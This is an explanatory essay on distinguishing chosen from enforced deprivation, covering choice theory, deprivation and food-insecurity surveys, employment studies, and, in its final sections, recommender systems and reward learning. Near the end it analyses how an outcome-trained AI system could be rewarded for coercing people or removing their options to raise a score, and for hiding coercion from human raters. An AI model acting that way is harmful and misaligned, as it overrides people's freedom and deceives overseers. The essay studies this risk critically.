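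The economist David Kreps analysed such choices in "A Representation Theorem for 'Preference for Flexibility'" (1979). *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value* (Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs, 2025) describes his idea as valuing larger sets because one's future preferences are uncertain. In Kreps's account, a person choosing a menu today imagines the moods she may be in later. She takes the value of the best thing on the menu in each mood, weights it by how much that mood matters to her, and adds up the results. If a woman thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that she will want to eat, and dinner would then be worth 40 to her, the kitchen is worth 10 per cent of 40, or 4.

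She should therefore refuse to pay 5. If she pays, she may think she is more likely to want dinner than she admits, or she may value having the choice for its own sake, as Sen argued people do. An observer can't tell which without independent evidence of how likely she is to eat. The same problem is harder to solve for the man who fasts. He may be certain that he will never use the kitchen and still pay for it, because he can't fast without a dinner to refuse. Kreps's theory would explain his choice by assuming that he is sometimes in a mood to eat. One could refute that explanation only by watching him for a long time, and even then a defender could say that the mood had not yet come.

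The theory does exclude some choices. It implies that a larger menu is never worse than a smaller one it contains. A dieter contradicts this when she pays extra for a room without a kitchen to avoid temptation. The theory also implies that if adding dinner to a menu brings no benefit, adding it to a larger menu that contains the first one brings none either.

*Keeping Doors Open* (Jiwoong Shin and Dan Ariely, 2004) measured what people give up to keep options. Players of a computer game clicked on doors to enter rooms, and each click inside a room earned them some money. The rooms paid the same on average. In one version of the game, doors that a player ignored shrank and eventually vanished unless the player used a click on them. These players kept going back to save doors, and so earned less than players whose doors did not vanish. They kept going back even when the researchers told them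 about the payoffs.

These players gave up money to keep doors open, though the rooms behind them were no better than the ones they were in. On the simplest reading of Kreps, that money is what the doors were worth to them. But in a further experiment, Shin and Ariely found initial evidence that players were trying to avoid a loss and did not want flexibility itself. What someone pays to keep an option may therefore depend on whether it is about to disappear. An assessor using such payments as a measure should also ask people what they would pay to gain the same option. If the two amounts are far apart, she hasn't found a single value for it.

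### Estimating capability from several achievements

The methods so far work only when an option appears, disappears or changes in price. The econometrician Jaya Krishnakumar proposed instead using differences among people or countries in several achievements at once. Her paper "Going Beyond Functionings to Capabilities" (2007) treats a capability as a latent variable, a quantity that is not observed directly but affects several things that are. She and Paola Ballon later applied the approach to household data from Bolivia.

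The model has two kinds of equation. In the first, each achievement, such as years of schooling, equals the hidden capability multiplied by the strength of the link between them, plus an error specific to that achievement. In the second, each capability depends on other capabilities and on outside causes, such as the region or the parents' circumstances. Krishnakumar and Ballon estimated two capabilities, knowledge and living conditions, and found that they were interdependent.

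A researcher can estimate how strongly a hidden capability affects people's achievements from the correlations between those achievements. Suppose one capability affects schooling, housing and regular meals, and we measure everything on a standard scale. If the errors are unrelated, two achievements can vary together only because of the capability, so their correlation is the product of the capability's effects on the two. If the correlation is 0.42 for schooling and housing, 0.48 for schooling and meals, and 0.56 for housing and meals, then the effect on schooling is the square root of 0.42 × 0.48 / 0.56, which is 0.6. The same calculation gives 0.7 for housing and 0.8 for meals. The researcher can then use these effects to give each household a score for its capability.

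In this model, "capability" is only a name for whatever makes the achievements vary together. Suppose every household has the same options, but the more austere ones leave school early, live in bare rooms and skip meals. If austerity lowers the three achievements with strengths of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the correlations between them do not change, and the model gives the most austere households the lowest capability scores. To read the scores as options, a researcher has to assume that people who decline one thing are no more likely to decline another. The Amish family, which does without several things for one reason, would contradict this. She also has to assume that the outside causes affect what people can do and not what they want. This is doubtful for region, because regions differ in their customs as well as their schools.

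With three achievements and one hidden variable, the model can reproduce almost any set of positive correlations, so a good fit is no evidence for it. A fourth achievement makes the model testable. Four achievements can be split into two pairs in three ways, and the model implies that the product of the two pairs' correlations is the same for each split. If the products differ, there is more than one hidden cause, perhaps both options and austerity. But the model will pass this test even if the only hidden cause is austerity rather than options.

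A better test is to score people whose options the researcher already knows. Monks who live simply beside a full larder and a good library should get high scores for nourishment and knowledge. If their scores are low, the model is measuring how people live rather than what they could have chosen.

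## Asking people what they could have done, and checking the answer

An assessor who wants to know whether people could have eaten can ask them. Methods based on price changes, empty shelves or hidden variables do without people's own accounts. Those accounts can also establish a minimum number of people who were not fasting, which a record of meals never could. If the assessor knows only that 200 villagers went without food, all 200 might have been fasting. If 60 of them say they had no money for food, and the assessor believes them, then at least 60 were not fasting.

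### "Don't want it" and "can't afford it"

In 1983 Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley surveyed British households about a list of items, including a car and a foreign holiday. Interviewers asked households that lacked an item whether they had chosen to go without it or could not afford it. Burchardt and Le Grand (2002), in *Constraint and Opportunity*, call this perhaps the most straightforward way to tell enforced from voluntary behaviour. Later researchers refined the method in Britain and, as *Are we all agreed* recounts, adopted it in Sweden, Finland and then across the European Union.

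Poverty researchers say people have an "enforced lack" when they go without something because they can't afford it, and they count only enforced lacks in their totals. *Consensual method*, a guide to the British surveys, gives the usual cut-off. A household is in "deprivation poverty" if it lacks three or more necessities because it can't afford them.

The European Union's yearly survey of income and living conditions, EU-SILC, has the same design for durable goods. A household without a car can answer that it can't afford one or that it has none for some other reason. For a week's holiday away from home, the interviewer asks only whether the household can afford it, not whether it went. A similar question about food would make Sen's fasting man easy to classify, because he can afford to eat, but his answer wouldn't show that he was hungry.

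The answer "some other reason" covers many different situations. A man who stays in Poland because the United States refused him a visa would give it when asked why he didn't go to Florida, and so would a man who prefers Poland. Citing the economist Anthony Atkinson, Burchardt and Le Grand make the similar point that where people live, or discrimination against them, can stop them from having something they could pay for.

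Both answers can also be true of the same person. The devout woman with an empty larder could not have bought dinner and did not want it. If the interviewer accepts only one reason, she may well give her faith, and the survey will class her with the man whose larder is full.

### Eight questions about food

The Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) puts the reason into the question itself. FAO's *Food Insecurity Experience Scale Survey Modules* contains eight yes-or-no questions. Interviewers ask whether, in the last 12 months, there was a time when the person

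1. worried that she would not have enough food
2. was unable to eat healthy and nutritious food
3. ate only a few kinds of food
4. had to skip a meal
5. ate less than she thought she should
6. lived in a household that ran out of food
7. was hungry but did not eat
8. went without eating for a whole day

and every question ends with some version of "because of a lack of money or other resources". A man who goes hungry for his religion should answer no to all eight.

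Each person's score is the number of yes answers, from 0 to 8. FAO's *The Food Insecurity Experience Scale* explains that statisticians use the score to estimate how likely each person is to be moderately or severely food insecure. The cutoff for moderate food insecurity is the severity of question 5, and the cutoff for severe food insecurity is the severity of question 8. The polling company Gallup has put the questions to people aged 15 or over in more than 140 countries, usually about 1,000 people in each.

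The latest results are in the World Health Organization's *Global hunger levels ease for third consecutive year as regional disparities persist* (2026), which summarises a report by five UN agencies. In 2025 about 2.1 billion people, or 25.8 per cent of the world's population, were moderately or severely food insecure, down from 27.1 per cent in 2024. In Africa the figure was 56.6 per cent. The summary's figure for hunger is much lower, at 7.8 per cent or about 645 million people, but hunger is measured separately, without asking people. *The Food Insecurity Experience Scale* (Ballard, Kepple and Cafiero, 2013) explains that FAO estimates hunger from each country's food supply and its people's energy needs, so the estimate does not identify who is hungry.

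The eight questions separate fasting from starving only if people notice the words about money. Some survey organisers seem to worry that they won't. The *WAMM Nutrition Research Protocol* has a very similar question about going a whole day and night without food, and its notes say that a person who chooses not to eat because she is fasting or on a diet should not answer yes. India's survey of older people puts the instruction in the question itself. *Food insecurity and cognitive function in older adults* quotes the wording, which tells people to exclude fasting and other restrictions for religious or health reasons.

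Interviews with American college students support this worry. *College students' interpretations of food security questions* describes how students understood a similar American set of questions. Some had completely overlooked the words about money. After rereading the question, one of them decided, "I think I can afford all that with the foods I need." Others thought only of their dining-hall meal plan and ignored their other sources of support. These students were not keeping religious fasts, but a person who fasts and overlooks the same words would make the same mistake.

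Small differences in wording probably affect how people who observe Ramadan answer. They eat nothing between dawn and sunset and then have a meal. FAO's 30-day version asks about "a whole day and night without eating anything at all", so they can truthfully answer no even if they miss the reason at the end of the question. The 12-month version mentions only "a whole day", which some people will take to mean the hours of daylight. Every 12-month period also includes about a month of Ramadan, but a 30-day period may include all of it or none, so the 30-day results could depend on when the interviews take place.

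Suppose a woman misses the words about money and, thinking of Ramadan, answers yes to questions 4, 7 and 8. She scores 3, the same as a man who worried about food, could not eat healthily and ate only a few kinds of food. But her answers are odd, because most people who go a whole day without food for lack of money have also worried about running out of it. FAO's analysts look for highly erratic patterns like hers when they check the quality of the data. This check works well for finding people who misread the questions, though it won't find someone who misreads only one.

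An error of one percentage point in the world figure would amount to about 80 million people. But if people make the same mistake every year, it hardly affects the trend, so the fall from 27.1 to 25.8 per cent is more reliable than either number.

The eight questions also test whether food was available, because they count only a lack of money or other resources. The believer whose neighbours would beat him for eating and the woman with anorexia both have money, so they score 0 if they answer accurately. An assessor who thinks threats or illness can make food unavailable would need to ask about those separately.

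### Asking people what they are able to do

Other researchers ask people directly what they are able to do. In 2012 Hareth Al-Janabi, Terry Flynn and Joanna Coast published ICECAP-A, a questionnaire that helps health economists judge treatments by more than their effect on health. It has five questions, on stability, attachment, autonomy, achievement and enjoyment. Each has four possible answers, and the best one for achievement is "I can achieve and progress in all aspects of my life."

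When a question asks what someone "can" do, the person answering has to settle the issues from the section on availability herself. She decides how much she would have to give up before an option no longer counts, and whether a chance she has never tried to take counts. She also answers for each of the five topics separately, so a woman who could have either a career or a close family life, but not both, may give the best answer to both questions.

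It is hard to tell from the answers alone whether people understand "can" in the intended sense. An investigator could ask the same people both what they can do and what they do, but if the two answers nearly always matched, it might be because people take up nearly all their options or because they read "can" as "do". She would learn more by asking people whose circumstances she already knew, such as the monks with the good library.

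Paul Anand and colleagues based a longer British questionnaire, described in "The Development of Capability Indicators" (2009), on Martha Nussbaum's list of central capabilities. Some of the questions are about obstacles, such as whether anything prevents the person from moving home. These answers are easier to check, because someone who says she can't move for lack of money has named a cause an investigator can look into.

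### Two ways of counting people who choose not to work

Burchardt and Le Grand compared what people said they wanted in paid work with what their circumstances suggested they could have. They used 1998–99 interviews from the British Household Panel Survey, an annual survey of the same adults, and looked at men aged 16 to 64 and women aged 16 to 59. They counted everyone without paid work as non-employed, including students, carers and people who had retired early. This group made up 20 per cent of the men and 32 per cent of the women.

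Burchardt and Le Grand assumed that people can do what similar people do, where "similar" means alike in the things a person can't control. If a woman is like her neighbour in all these things, and the neighbour has a job, then a job was open to her as well. People disagree about what a person can't control, so Burchardt and Le Grand used four lists, each longer than the last.

Burchardt and Le Grand first assumed that everyone out of work had chosen to be. For each list of factors, they used those factors to estimate every person's chance of having a job. They classed a person without a job as apparently out of work by choice if that chance was at least average for their sex. Everyone else without a job had a constraint that might explain it. The table shows the share of people without jobs whom this method classes as out of work by choice. The figures in the second row come from the study's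 rounded percentages.

| Factors treated as beyond a person's control | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Age, ethnicity and parents' social class | 35% | 50% |
| Those, plus health | 25% | 47% |
| Those, plus education and past work | 20% | 31% |
| Those, plus local unemployment, housing and family | 20% | 25% |

The shortest list gives a voluntary share close to twice that from the longest, according to *Constraint and opportunity* (2002), the Centre for Analysis of Social Exclusion's summary of the study. The people are the same in every row. A politician who thinks a bad back is no excuse and one who thinks a lack of qualifications is a good excuse can both find support in the same interviews.

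The shortest list gives implausible results, though. The men it classes as out of work by choice had much lower household incomes than those it classes as constrained, and 43 per cent of them were disabled. Under the longest list, only 5 per cent of the men classed as out of work by choice were disabled, and 82 per cent were homeowners. Burchardt and Le Grand describe this group as appearing to have plenty of choices.

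The method has to use the same list for everyone, which is sometimes unfair. A recent graduate who rents a room can move to a town with more jobs. A couple with children at school and a house that has lost value can hardly do so, but the method treats where people live the same way in both cases.

Past work is a more serious problem. Burchardt and Le Grand measured it as the share of years since age 16 that a person had spent in employment. A woman who has never wanted a paid job will have a low share, so the method gives her a low chance of working and counts her preference for staying at home as a constraint. Burchardt and Le Grand acknowledge that they can't observe people's disposition to work and that it probably affects both past and present employment. This may account for some of the drop from 47 to 31 per cent among women.

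Burchardt and Le Grand then started again from the opposite assumption, that nobody had chosen to be out of work, and removed the people who seemed to have chosen it. They removed full-time students, who made up 22 per cent of the men without jobs. They also removed people who weren't looking for work and said no when interviewers asked "would you like to have a regular paid job", even for a few hours a week. They made an exception for those who were disabled, mentally ill or caring for someone for at least 35 hours a week, since such people might have said no because of their situation. This method classed 39 per cent of the men and 42 per cent of the women as voluntarily out of work. The figure for men was about twice the one from the longest list.

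If both methods were perfect, they would pick out the same people. The next table combines their results, again as percentages of everyone out of work. "Better chance" means an average or higher chance of working under the longest list.

| | Men, better chance | Men, lower chance | Women, better chance | Women, lower chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students and people who freely don't want a job | 8 | 31 | 13 | 29 |
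| Everyone else out of work | 9 | 52 | 11 | 47 |

Only 8 per cent of the men and 13 per cent of the women are voluntary on both counts. Burchardt and Le Grand think we can confidently say that these people chose not to work. The 9 per cent of men and 11 per cent of women below them in the table are indeterminate, because they want a job and people like them usually have one. They may face an obstacle that the survey missed, exaggerate their wish to work, or have been unlucky.

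Burchardt and Le Grand looked for signs of each explanation. Among the indeterminate men, 66 per cent had looked for work in the past four weeks, compared with 26 per cent of the men who wanted work but had a lower chance of it. The figures for women were 39 and 17 per cent. So the indeterminate group was probably not exaggerating. The indeterminate men also had lower household incomes than the men who were voluntarily out of work, £1,455 a month against £2,327. Burchardt and Le Grand say this would suggest that their opportunities really were limited. But people with less money also have more reason to want a job, so the income gap is weak evidence about their chances.

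Bad luck could explain why all the indeterminate men were out of work. Their average estimated chance of work was 0.92, and out of 100 men with that chance, about 8 would have no job even if all of them wanted one. The model also compares people only with one another. Burchardt and Le Grand note that some people are out of work even where unemployment is low, and may be no different from those with jobs. Similarly, each villager at the relief kitchen could have had the last meal, but they could not all have had it.

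Burchardt and Le Grand are too confident in calling the 52 per cent of men in the bottom row involuntarily out of work, because a "lower chance" of work only means a below-average one. Under the longest list, 29 per cent of all men had a lower chance, and 13 in every 29 of them were in work. Burchardt and Le Grand assume that a person can do what similar people do. On that premise, a job was also open to many of the men who were out of work, so the number with no option would be smaller than their cut-off implies.

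Burchardt and Le Grand rightly separate two questions that Mack and Lansley's interviewers combined. The 31 per cent of men at the top right are unlikely to get work and also don't want it. A survey that allows only one reason would have to put them in one group or the other. Burchardt and Le Grand write that these men have limited opportunities but do not currently regret the limits.

The study is also old, and 31 per cent of the panel's original members had dropped out by the time of these interviews. But Burchardt and Le Grand found similar proportions when they ran a simpler version on the much larger Labour Force Survey.

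### What people do after saying they want a job

Since 1967, interviewers for the US Current Population Survey have asked people who are neither working nor looking for work whether they want a job. Barnichon and Figura (2016), in *Declining Desire to Work and Downward Trends in Unemployment and Participation*, tracked what these people did next between 1994 and 2010. Those who said they wanted a job started working or looking for work at an average monthly rate of 0.62, compared with 0.05 for those who said they did not. The answers therefore help predict what people do.

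People's answers about whether they wanted a job predicted who would look for one, but they are little evidence of whether those people could have had one. Among people who had just started looking, those who had said they wanted a job found one at a monthly rate of 0.20, compared with 0.22 for those who had said they didn't.

Most of the people who entered the labour force after saying they didn't want a job went straight into work, without being recorded as unemployed in between. Some may have received an offer they had not expected. If so, "I don't want a job" sometimes meant "I don't want any job I think I could get".

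### When people stop wanting what they can't have

Nussbaum objected to questions like Mack and Lansley's because circumstances shape what people want. In Burchardt and Le Grand's example, a woman struggling to survive finds the idea of a second home so unrealistic that she says she doesn't want one, not that she can't afford it. This is an adaptive preference. The philosopher Jon Elster named his book on the subject, *Sour Grapes* (1983), after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less. A monk who has taught himself not to crave dinner has done the latter, but he would give an interviewer the same answer as someone who stopped wanting dinner because he couldn't get it.

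Sen's *Commodities and Capabilities* describes a survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine. In it, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 per cent of widows did, although widows in India were a particularly deprived group. A medical examination can check what people say about their health, but not what they say they wish for.

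Researchers can look for adaptation by comparing groups. *Poverty or preference* (McKay 2004) used two British surveys from 1999 and found that some social groups are more likely than others to say they lack a necessity by choice. Hick reports McKay's claim that older people, despite having lower incomes, were more likely than younger people to say they did not want the things they lacked. McKay also argued that the follow-up question in effect requires people to feel poor before they can count as poor.

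Suppose that 40 out of 100 pensioners and 40 out of 100 younger adults have no annual holiday. Of the pensioners, 30 say they don't want one and 10 say they can't afford one, while for the younger adults the numbers are reversed. By the usual count, 10 per cent of pensioners and 30 per cent of younger adults are deprived of a holiday. But if some of the 30 pensioners stopped wanting holidays because they could never pay for them, the true figure for pensioners is somewhere between 10 and 40 per cent. The two groups may be equally deprived, or the pensioners may simply prefer to stay at home.

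McKay's other evidence casts doubt on people's claims that they can't afford things. Families who said they couldn't afford two or more necessities always had some things that the public did not regard as necessities, and often had many. A family that says it can't afford warm coats but owns a games console may have preferred the console, but the console could also have been a present, or the family might have bought it before the father lost his job. Even if the family did choose the console, it may have been able to afford either the coats or the console but not both. Lists of possessions don't settle which of these is true, because they don't show when people got things or what they paid.

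He also found only limited agreement about which items families should be able to afford. That is a problem if the list is meant to represent public opinion, but it matters less for telling choice from constraint, because whether a household could have a holiday doesn't depend on whether the public thinks holidays are necessary.

Researchers could respond to McKay by dropping the follow-up question and counting everyone who lacks an item as deprived. *Poverty, preference or pensioners* (Hick, 2013) considers whether they should. This would remove the bias against pensioners who have stopped wanting things, but it would also count every vegetarian household as deprived of meat, which is the mistake Mack and Lansley's question was meant to prevent.

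Other researchers keep the question but don't rely on any single answer. The British measure counts people as poor only if they say they can't afford at least three necessities, so a family that says "can't afford" too readily about one item won't count as poor on that answer alone. It still misses a poor pensioner who says "don't want" about everything. The economist Brian Nolan and the sociologist Christopher Whelan instead ignored the stated reason and checked income. They counted people as poor if they lacked necessities and also had low incomes, which implies that people with higher incomes who lacked them had chosen to. Burchardt and Le Grand object that this overlooks differences in need. A disabled man, for example, may have an income above the line but spend the difference on the taxis and heating he needs.

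A better test would be to offer a free holiday to both rich and poor pensioners who had said they didn't want one. Many of the rich might accept, since people often take free things that they wouldn't buy. But if the poor accepted much more often, lack of money had probably influenced their original answer. The test would miss this influence in some people, because someone who has lived without holidays for 50 years may have permanently stopped wanting one.

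FAO rejects the view that its food questions are "subjective", on the grounds that statisticians analyse the eight answers together and can estimate the error in the result. Frongillo (2022) reviews the evidence on scales like this and finds them reliable, and accurate in comparison with definitive measures, though answers to some questions depend on the context. That is good evidence that the scale measures something real. But the line for moderate food insecurity depends on question 5, about eating less "than you thought you should". If the people of a poor region have come to think that one meal a day is enough, they will answer no. Statisticians can detect one question that works differently in one country, because the answers to it don't fit the pattern of the others. But if lower expectations change the answers to all the questions together, the answers still fit the model, and the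 region looks less hungry than it is.

Stated wishes can also change for reasons other than giving up. Barnichon and Figura report that 930,000 fewer American women aged 25 to 55 outside the labour force wanted a job in 2001 than in 1994. They attribute 50 to 70 per cent of the decline among mothers to changes in welfare payments and tax credits for low-income families. An assessor who took "I don't want a job" as a fact about a woman's character would have reached different conclusions in 1994 and 2001 because the law had changed.

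### Shame, ignorance and answering for others

People can also know that they went without and not want to say so. A man who skips dinner so that his children can eat may tell an interviewer that he wasn't hungry. In American interviews about food questions, some people said they "never" lacked enough money for food while describing how they relied on food pantries. They may have been ashamed, or they may have reasoned that the pantry gave them enough food. An investigator can look for hidden need by interviewing known pantry users and counting how many report no need. She can also let people answer in private, as the British panel did by putting its questions on anxiety and feelings of self-worth in a booklet that people filled in themselves.

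Ignorance usually makes people overstate their constraints. The woman who doesn't know about the nearby relief office will sincerely say that she went hungry for lack of money, and her answer will place her on the food scale with people who have nowhere to go. Also asking which sources of free food she knows of would separate her from them.

The person who answers a food survey is often not the person who went without. FAO offers a household version of its scale in which one member answers for "you or others in your household". In the survey behind *Thailand Prevalence and Profile of Food Insecurity in Households*, interviewers questioned whoever prepared the food. The cook is a sensible choice because she knows whether the rice ran out, but she may not know that her son gives away his lunch, and may not admit that she serves her daughters less than her sons. A household answer can therefore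 hide differences like those Sen reported in rural India, where girls were more undernourished than boys, sometimes within the same family.

A single yes from a household also doesn't show whether one member skipped a meal or all six did. The individual version avoids this problem for adults, but Gallup interviews nobody under 15, so someone else has to answer for a small child. Parents who included the child in their fast could truthfully say that nobody in the house went hungry for lack of money. An investigator can interview two adults from the same home separately and compare their answers to see how well one person can answer for another. For a small child, weighing would be a better check than asking the parents.

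## What a system trained on outcomes learns about options

A machine-learning system that receives only a list of who ate can't ask why someone went without dinner, as an interviewer could. Many systems now learn from records like this. For example, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training a language model on "love" reactions, which are heart emojis that users can attach to its replies.

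In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a number after each one, and training makes the actions that earn higher numbers more likely. In an outcome-trained system the number depends only on the recorded result. Write J(y) for the number that result y earns, and P(y | a) for the probability that action a leads to y. Training then favours the action with the highest expected number,

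E[J | a] = Σ P(y | a) J(y),

where the sum runs over all possible results. The choice set S does not appear in this formula. A man who fasts beside a full larder has the result u, for undernourished, and earns the system J(u). If a thief empties the larder and the man goes hungry, the result is again u and the system again earns J(u). The difference between u/{u, w} and u/{u} is therefore worth J(u) − J(u) = 0, and training gives the system no reason to protect the man's dinner or replace it.

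Training can also favour removing an option. Suppose some people choose an option that lowers the score, as fasting does when the score counts meals. If the system can easily remove that option, and tries doing so during training, the score rises and training reinforces the removal. Training also reinforces adding an option when people who get it go on to score better, so a system trained on meals will often feed the starving woman. The system expands people's options only where they use them in ways that raise the score.

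### Two policies that score the same

In a village of 1,000 people, 150 are starving and 50 are fasting. Policy P feeds 100 of the starving. Policy Q feeds 50 of the starving and sends guards to make the 50 fasters eat the food in their own larders.

| | Before | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating freely | 800 | 900 | 850 |
| Eating under guard | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Fasting | 50 | 50 | 0 |
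| Starving | 150 | 50 | 100 |
| Total not eating | 200 | 100 | 100 |

A system trained on the bottom row gives both policies the same score, so training favours the cheaper one. Suppose it costs 3 to get food to a starving person and 1 to guard a person who is fasting. Policy P costs 300 and policy Q costs 200, so training favours Q, although Q leaves twice as many people starving.

The tie isn't essential. With a budget of 300, the system does best by forcing all 50 fasters to eat and spending the remaining 250 on feeding 83 starving people. That leaves 67 people without food, compared with 100 under policy P. If guards cost more than food, the system would feed the starving first, but only because food would be cheaper.

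The incentive to use force gets stronger as the relief effort succeeds. Fasters make up a quarter of the people not eating at the start, but half under policy P. Once the village has fed all 150 starving people, forcing the fasters to eat is the only way left to improve the score. A human official with the same target would face the same incentive, but might refuse to act on it.

Some writers on AI ethics have drawn on the capability approach for this reason. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) cites the example of fasting and starving. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) builds a formal model in which a person's freedom is her capability set, and treats coercion and unjustified paternalism as separate moral failures. Policy Q looks like paternalism if the guards act for the fasters' health, and more like plain coercion if they act to improve the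 figures.

The system would leave the fasters alone if it learned what people want and not just whether they eat. But it would have to learn what they want from what they do, and that requires knowing what else they could have done.

### Items that a user never saw

Recommender systems, which pick the songs, films or products a website displays, have long learned people's tastes from their clicks. In *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation*, Liang, Charlin and colleagues (2015) built a model that gives each pair of a user and an item a hidden yes-or-no value for whether the user saw the item. A click proves that she did, but if she didn't click, she may or may not have seen it.

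The model estimates the hidden values from the user's other choices. In a simplified version of the calculation, suppose a listener has a 60 per cent chance of having come across a song, and someone with her tastes who came across it would play it 90 per cent of the time. She hasn't played it. The chance that she came across it and didn't play it is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and the chance that she never came across it is 0.4, so the probability that she knows the song is 0.06/0.46, or 13 per cent. If someone with her tastes would play it only 10 per cent of the time, the probability rises to 57 per cent. The model therefore gives little weight to the missing play in the first case and counts it as a sign of dislike in the second.

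One listener played only songs by the rock bands Radiohead and Interpol. The model inferred that she probably hadn't come across their other songs, but had passed over most of the popular songs by other artists. The researchers compared their model with the standard method, which gives the same low weight to every item a user didn't choose, on songs, scientific papers, bookmarks and visits to places. They hid some of each user's choices and checked how many of the hidden choices each method ranked near the top. On one measure, the new model scored higher than the standard method for bookmarks (0.139 against 0.128) and songs (0.201 against 0.195), but slightly lower for visits to places (0.118 against 0.122).

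These gains show only that the model predicts clicks slightly better. The researchers had no record of what users saw and passed over, so they could not check the inferred exposure directly. The inference also assumes that people usually take what suits their tastes, so a Radiohead fan who has heard one of the band's songs and hates it will look like someone who has never heard it.

*Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback* (2019) uses a simpler model, in which a user clicks on an item if and only if she has come across it and it is relevant to her. The number of clicks therefore does not show how many users came across the item, just as the number of villagers not eating did not show how many had food.

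A platform that logs what it displays can partly separate the items a user passed over from the items the user never saw. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that a naive training objective treats every item as if the user had seen it. The usual correction divides each click by the probability that the platform showed the item, so if it showed a book to 1 user in 100, each click on the book counts 100 times. This gives the right answer on average, but a few lucky clicks on rarely shown items can dominate the result. The method can't help with items the platform never showed, because they have no clicks to reweight.

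Even a complete log of what users were shown doesn't reveal which items they rejected. *Improving Sequential Recommenders through Counterfactual Augmentation of System Exposure* (2025) argues that a user may be interested in items she saw and didn't click. A system can also misjudge an item because it usually appeared next to very popular or very unpopular alternatives, according to *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025). Models that learn from choices within a known set of alternatives reduce this error.

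The system's own choices then shape its next round of data. Suppose a shop's customers like two books equally, and half of those who see either one buy it. The shop shows the first book to 90 customers and the second to 10, and sells 45 copies and 5. If it then displays only the bestseller, the second book stops selling, and the next round of training treats this as lack of demand. The shop has removed an option without anyone deciding to. *Unbiased Recommender Systems with Implicit Feedback* (2026) describes this "rich-get-richer" loop as a continuing problem. *Retrievable but Unencountered* (2026) finds the same problem in university libraries, where an ebook that nobody has opened may be one that nobody has come across. *From Waste to Discovery* (2026), on the shopping site Taobao, tries to use items that the site's model scored highly for a user but never displayed to her. Those scores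 are still predictions, and the site can find out whether she wants the items only by showing them to her.

*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommender trained by reinforcement learning and calls users' feedback a direct reflection of their real preferences. In live tests, training on that feedback raised time spent in the app by 0.30 per cent, compared with 0.27 per cent for training on a separate reward model. But time spent could rise by the same amount whether the app was showing people more of what they prefer or had stopped showing them something they would have watched briefly and been satisfied with.

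### Learning tastes from the wrong choice set

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) studies what happens when a robot infers a person's goals from her behaviour but is mistaken about her options. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she didn't notice a cheaper, fuller packet beside it. A robot that assumes she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy packaging and paying more.

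The robot in their study assumes that people choose better options more often. If r(c) is how much the person values option c, the probability that she picks c from the set C is

P(c) = exp(βr(c)) / Σ exp(βr(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C and β measures how reliably she picks the best one.

A robot that is wrong about C can draw a false conclusion when it sees the starving woman go hungry. Suppose β is 1 and the robot starts by giving equal probability to her valuing dinner 3 units more than an empty plate and to her valuing it 3 units less. If it wrongly assumes that she could have had dinner, the probability of her going hungry is about 5 per cent if she wants dinner and 95 per cent if she doesn't, so seeing her go hungry makes it 95 per cent sure that she prefers to. But the correct set contains only the empty plate. She was certain to go hungry whatever she wanted,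 so seeing it is no evidence about her wishes, and the robot should still give the two possibilities equal probability.

Freedman and colleagues tested mistakes about a person's choice set in four simulated 20-by-20 grids, where lava covered some of the squares. A simulated person chose the best path in her choice set. A robot then inferred her goals twice, once using her true set and once using a wrong one, and planned a path each time. Regret is how much worse, by her real goals, the robot's path was when it used the wrong set. They ran 24 trials for each kind of mistake.

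| Robot's assumed set | Could the person take the best path? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller than hers, and inside it | Yes | 0.04 |
| Larger than hers, and containing it | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping hers | Yes | −0.001 |
| Larger than hers, and containing it | No | 0.228 |
| Partly overlapping hers | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of mistake, so a wrong choice set often made no difference to what the robot did. The high average in the bottom row comes from a few trials with very high regret, up to 24.7. In one example of this kind, the person had only two long paths through lava and took the slightly better one. The robot assumed that her other options were all shorter paths with less lava, so it concluded that she liked long walks and lava, which is the opposite of the truth.

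The researchers prove that the robot's expected regret is zero if the person would choose the same thing from either of two sets and the robot is equally likely to mistake each set for the other. This is why the regrets of 0.04 and −0.04 cancel. Real mistakes are unlikely to be so balanced, because people who study choices tend to assume that everyone had the full set of options, as Barseghyan and colleagues noted of economists.

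Freedman and colleagues suggest erring on the side of assuming too many options rather than too few, because this makes the disastrous kind of mistake less likely. That is poor advice for the village. A robot that assumes the starving woman could have eaten dinner gives her more options than she has, and the best one is missing from her real set. Mean regret in that case was 0.228. The experiments can't show how often each mistake occurs among real people, because the researchers simulated the people and mostly drew their choice sets at random, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

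Later work has mostly kept the assumption that the designer knows the choice set. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) models each piece of feedback as a choice from a given set. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the robot identifies which of a person's goals her demonstrations left unclear, then asks her to choose between two paths. That partly avoids the problem, because the two paths offered are known. Her answer helps show what she wants, but not whether she could have had it before.

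### Whether human raters can fill the gap

Designers often train systems on people's ratings as well as on recorded results. A rater who reads that guards forced 50 people to eat will probably rate policy Q lower. If the training signal includes that judgement, the system is no longer trained on outcomes alone.

A penalty for forcing people to eat discourages force only if it is large enough. Suppose each extra person who eats earns the system 1 point, and raters notice a share q of the forced meals and deduct d points for each. Forcing a faster to eat then earns 1 − qd points on average, so training discourages this only if qd is above 1. If raters notice one forced meal in ten, they have to deduct more than 10 points for each one they notice. Training also rewards any change that makes force harder to notice.

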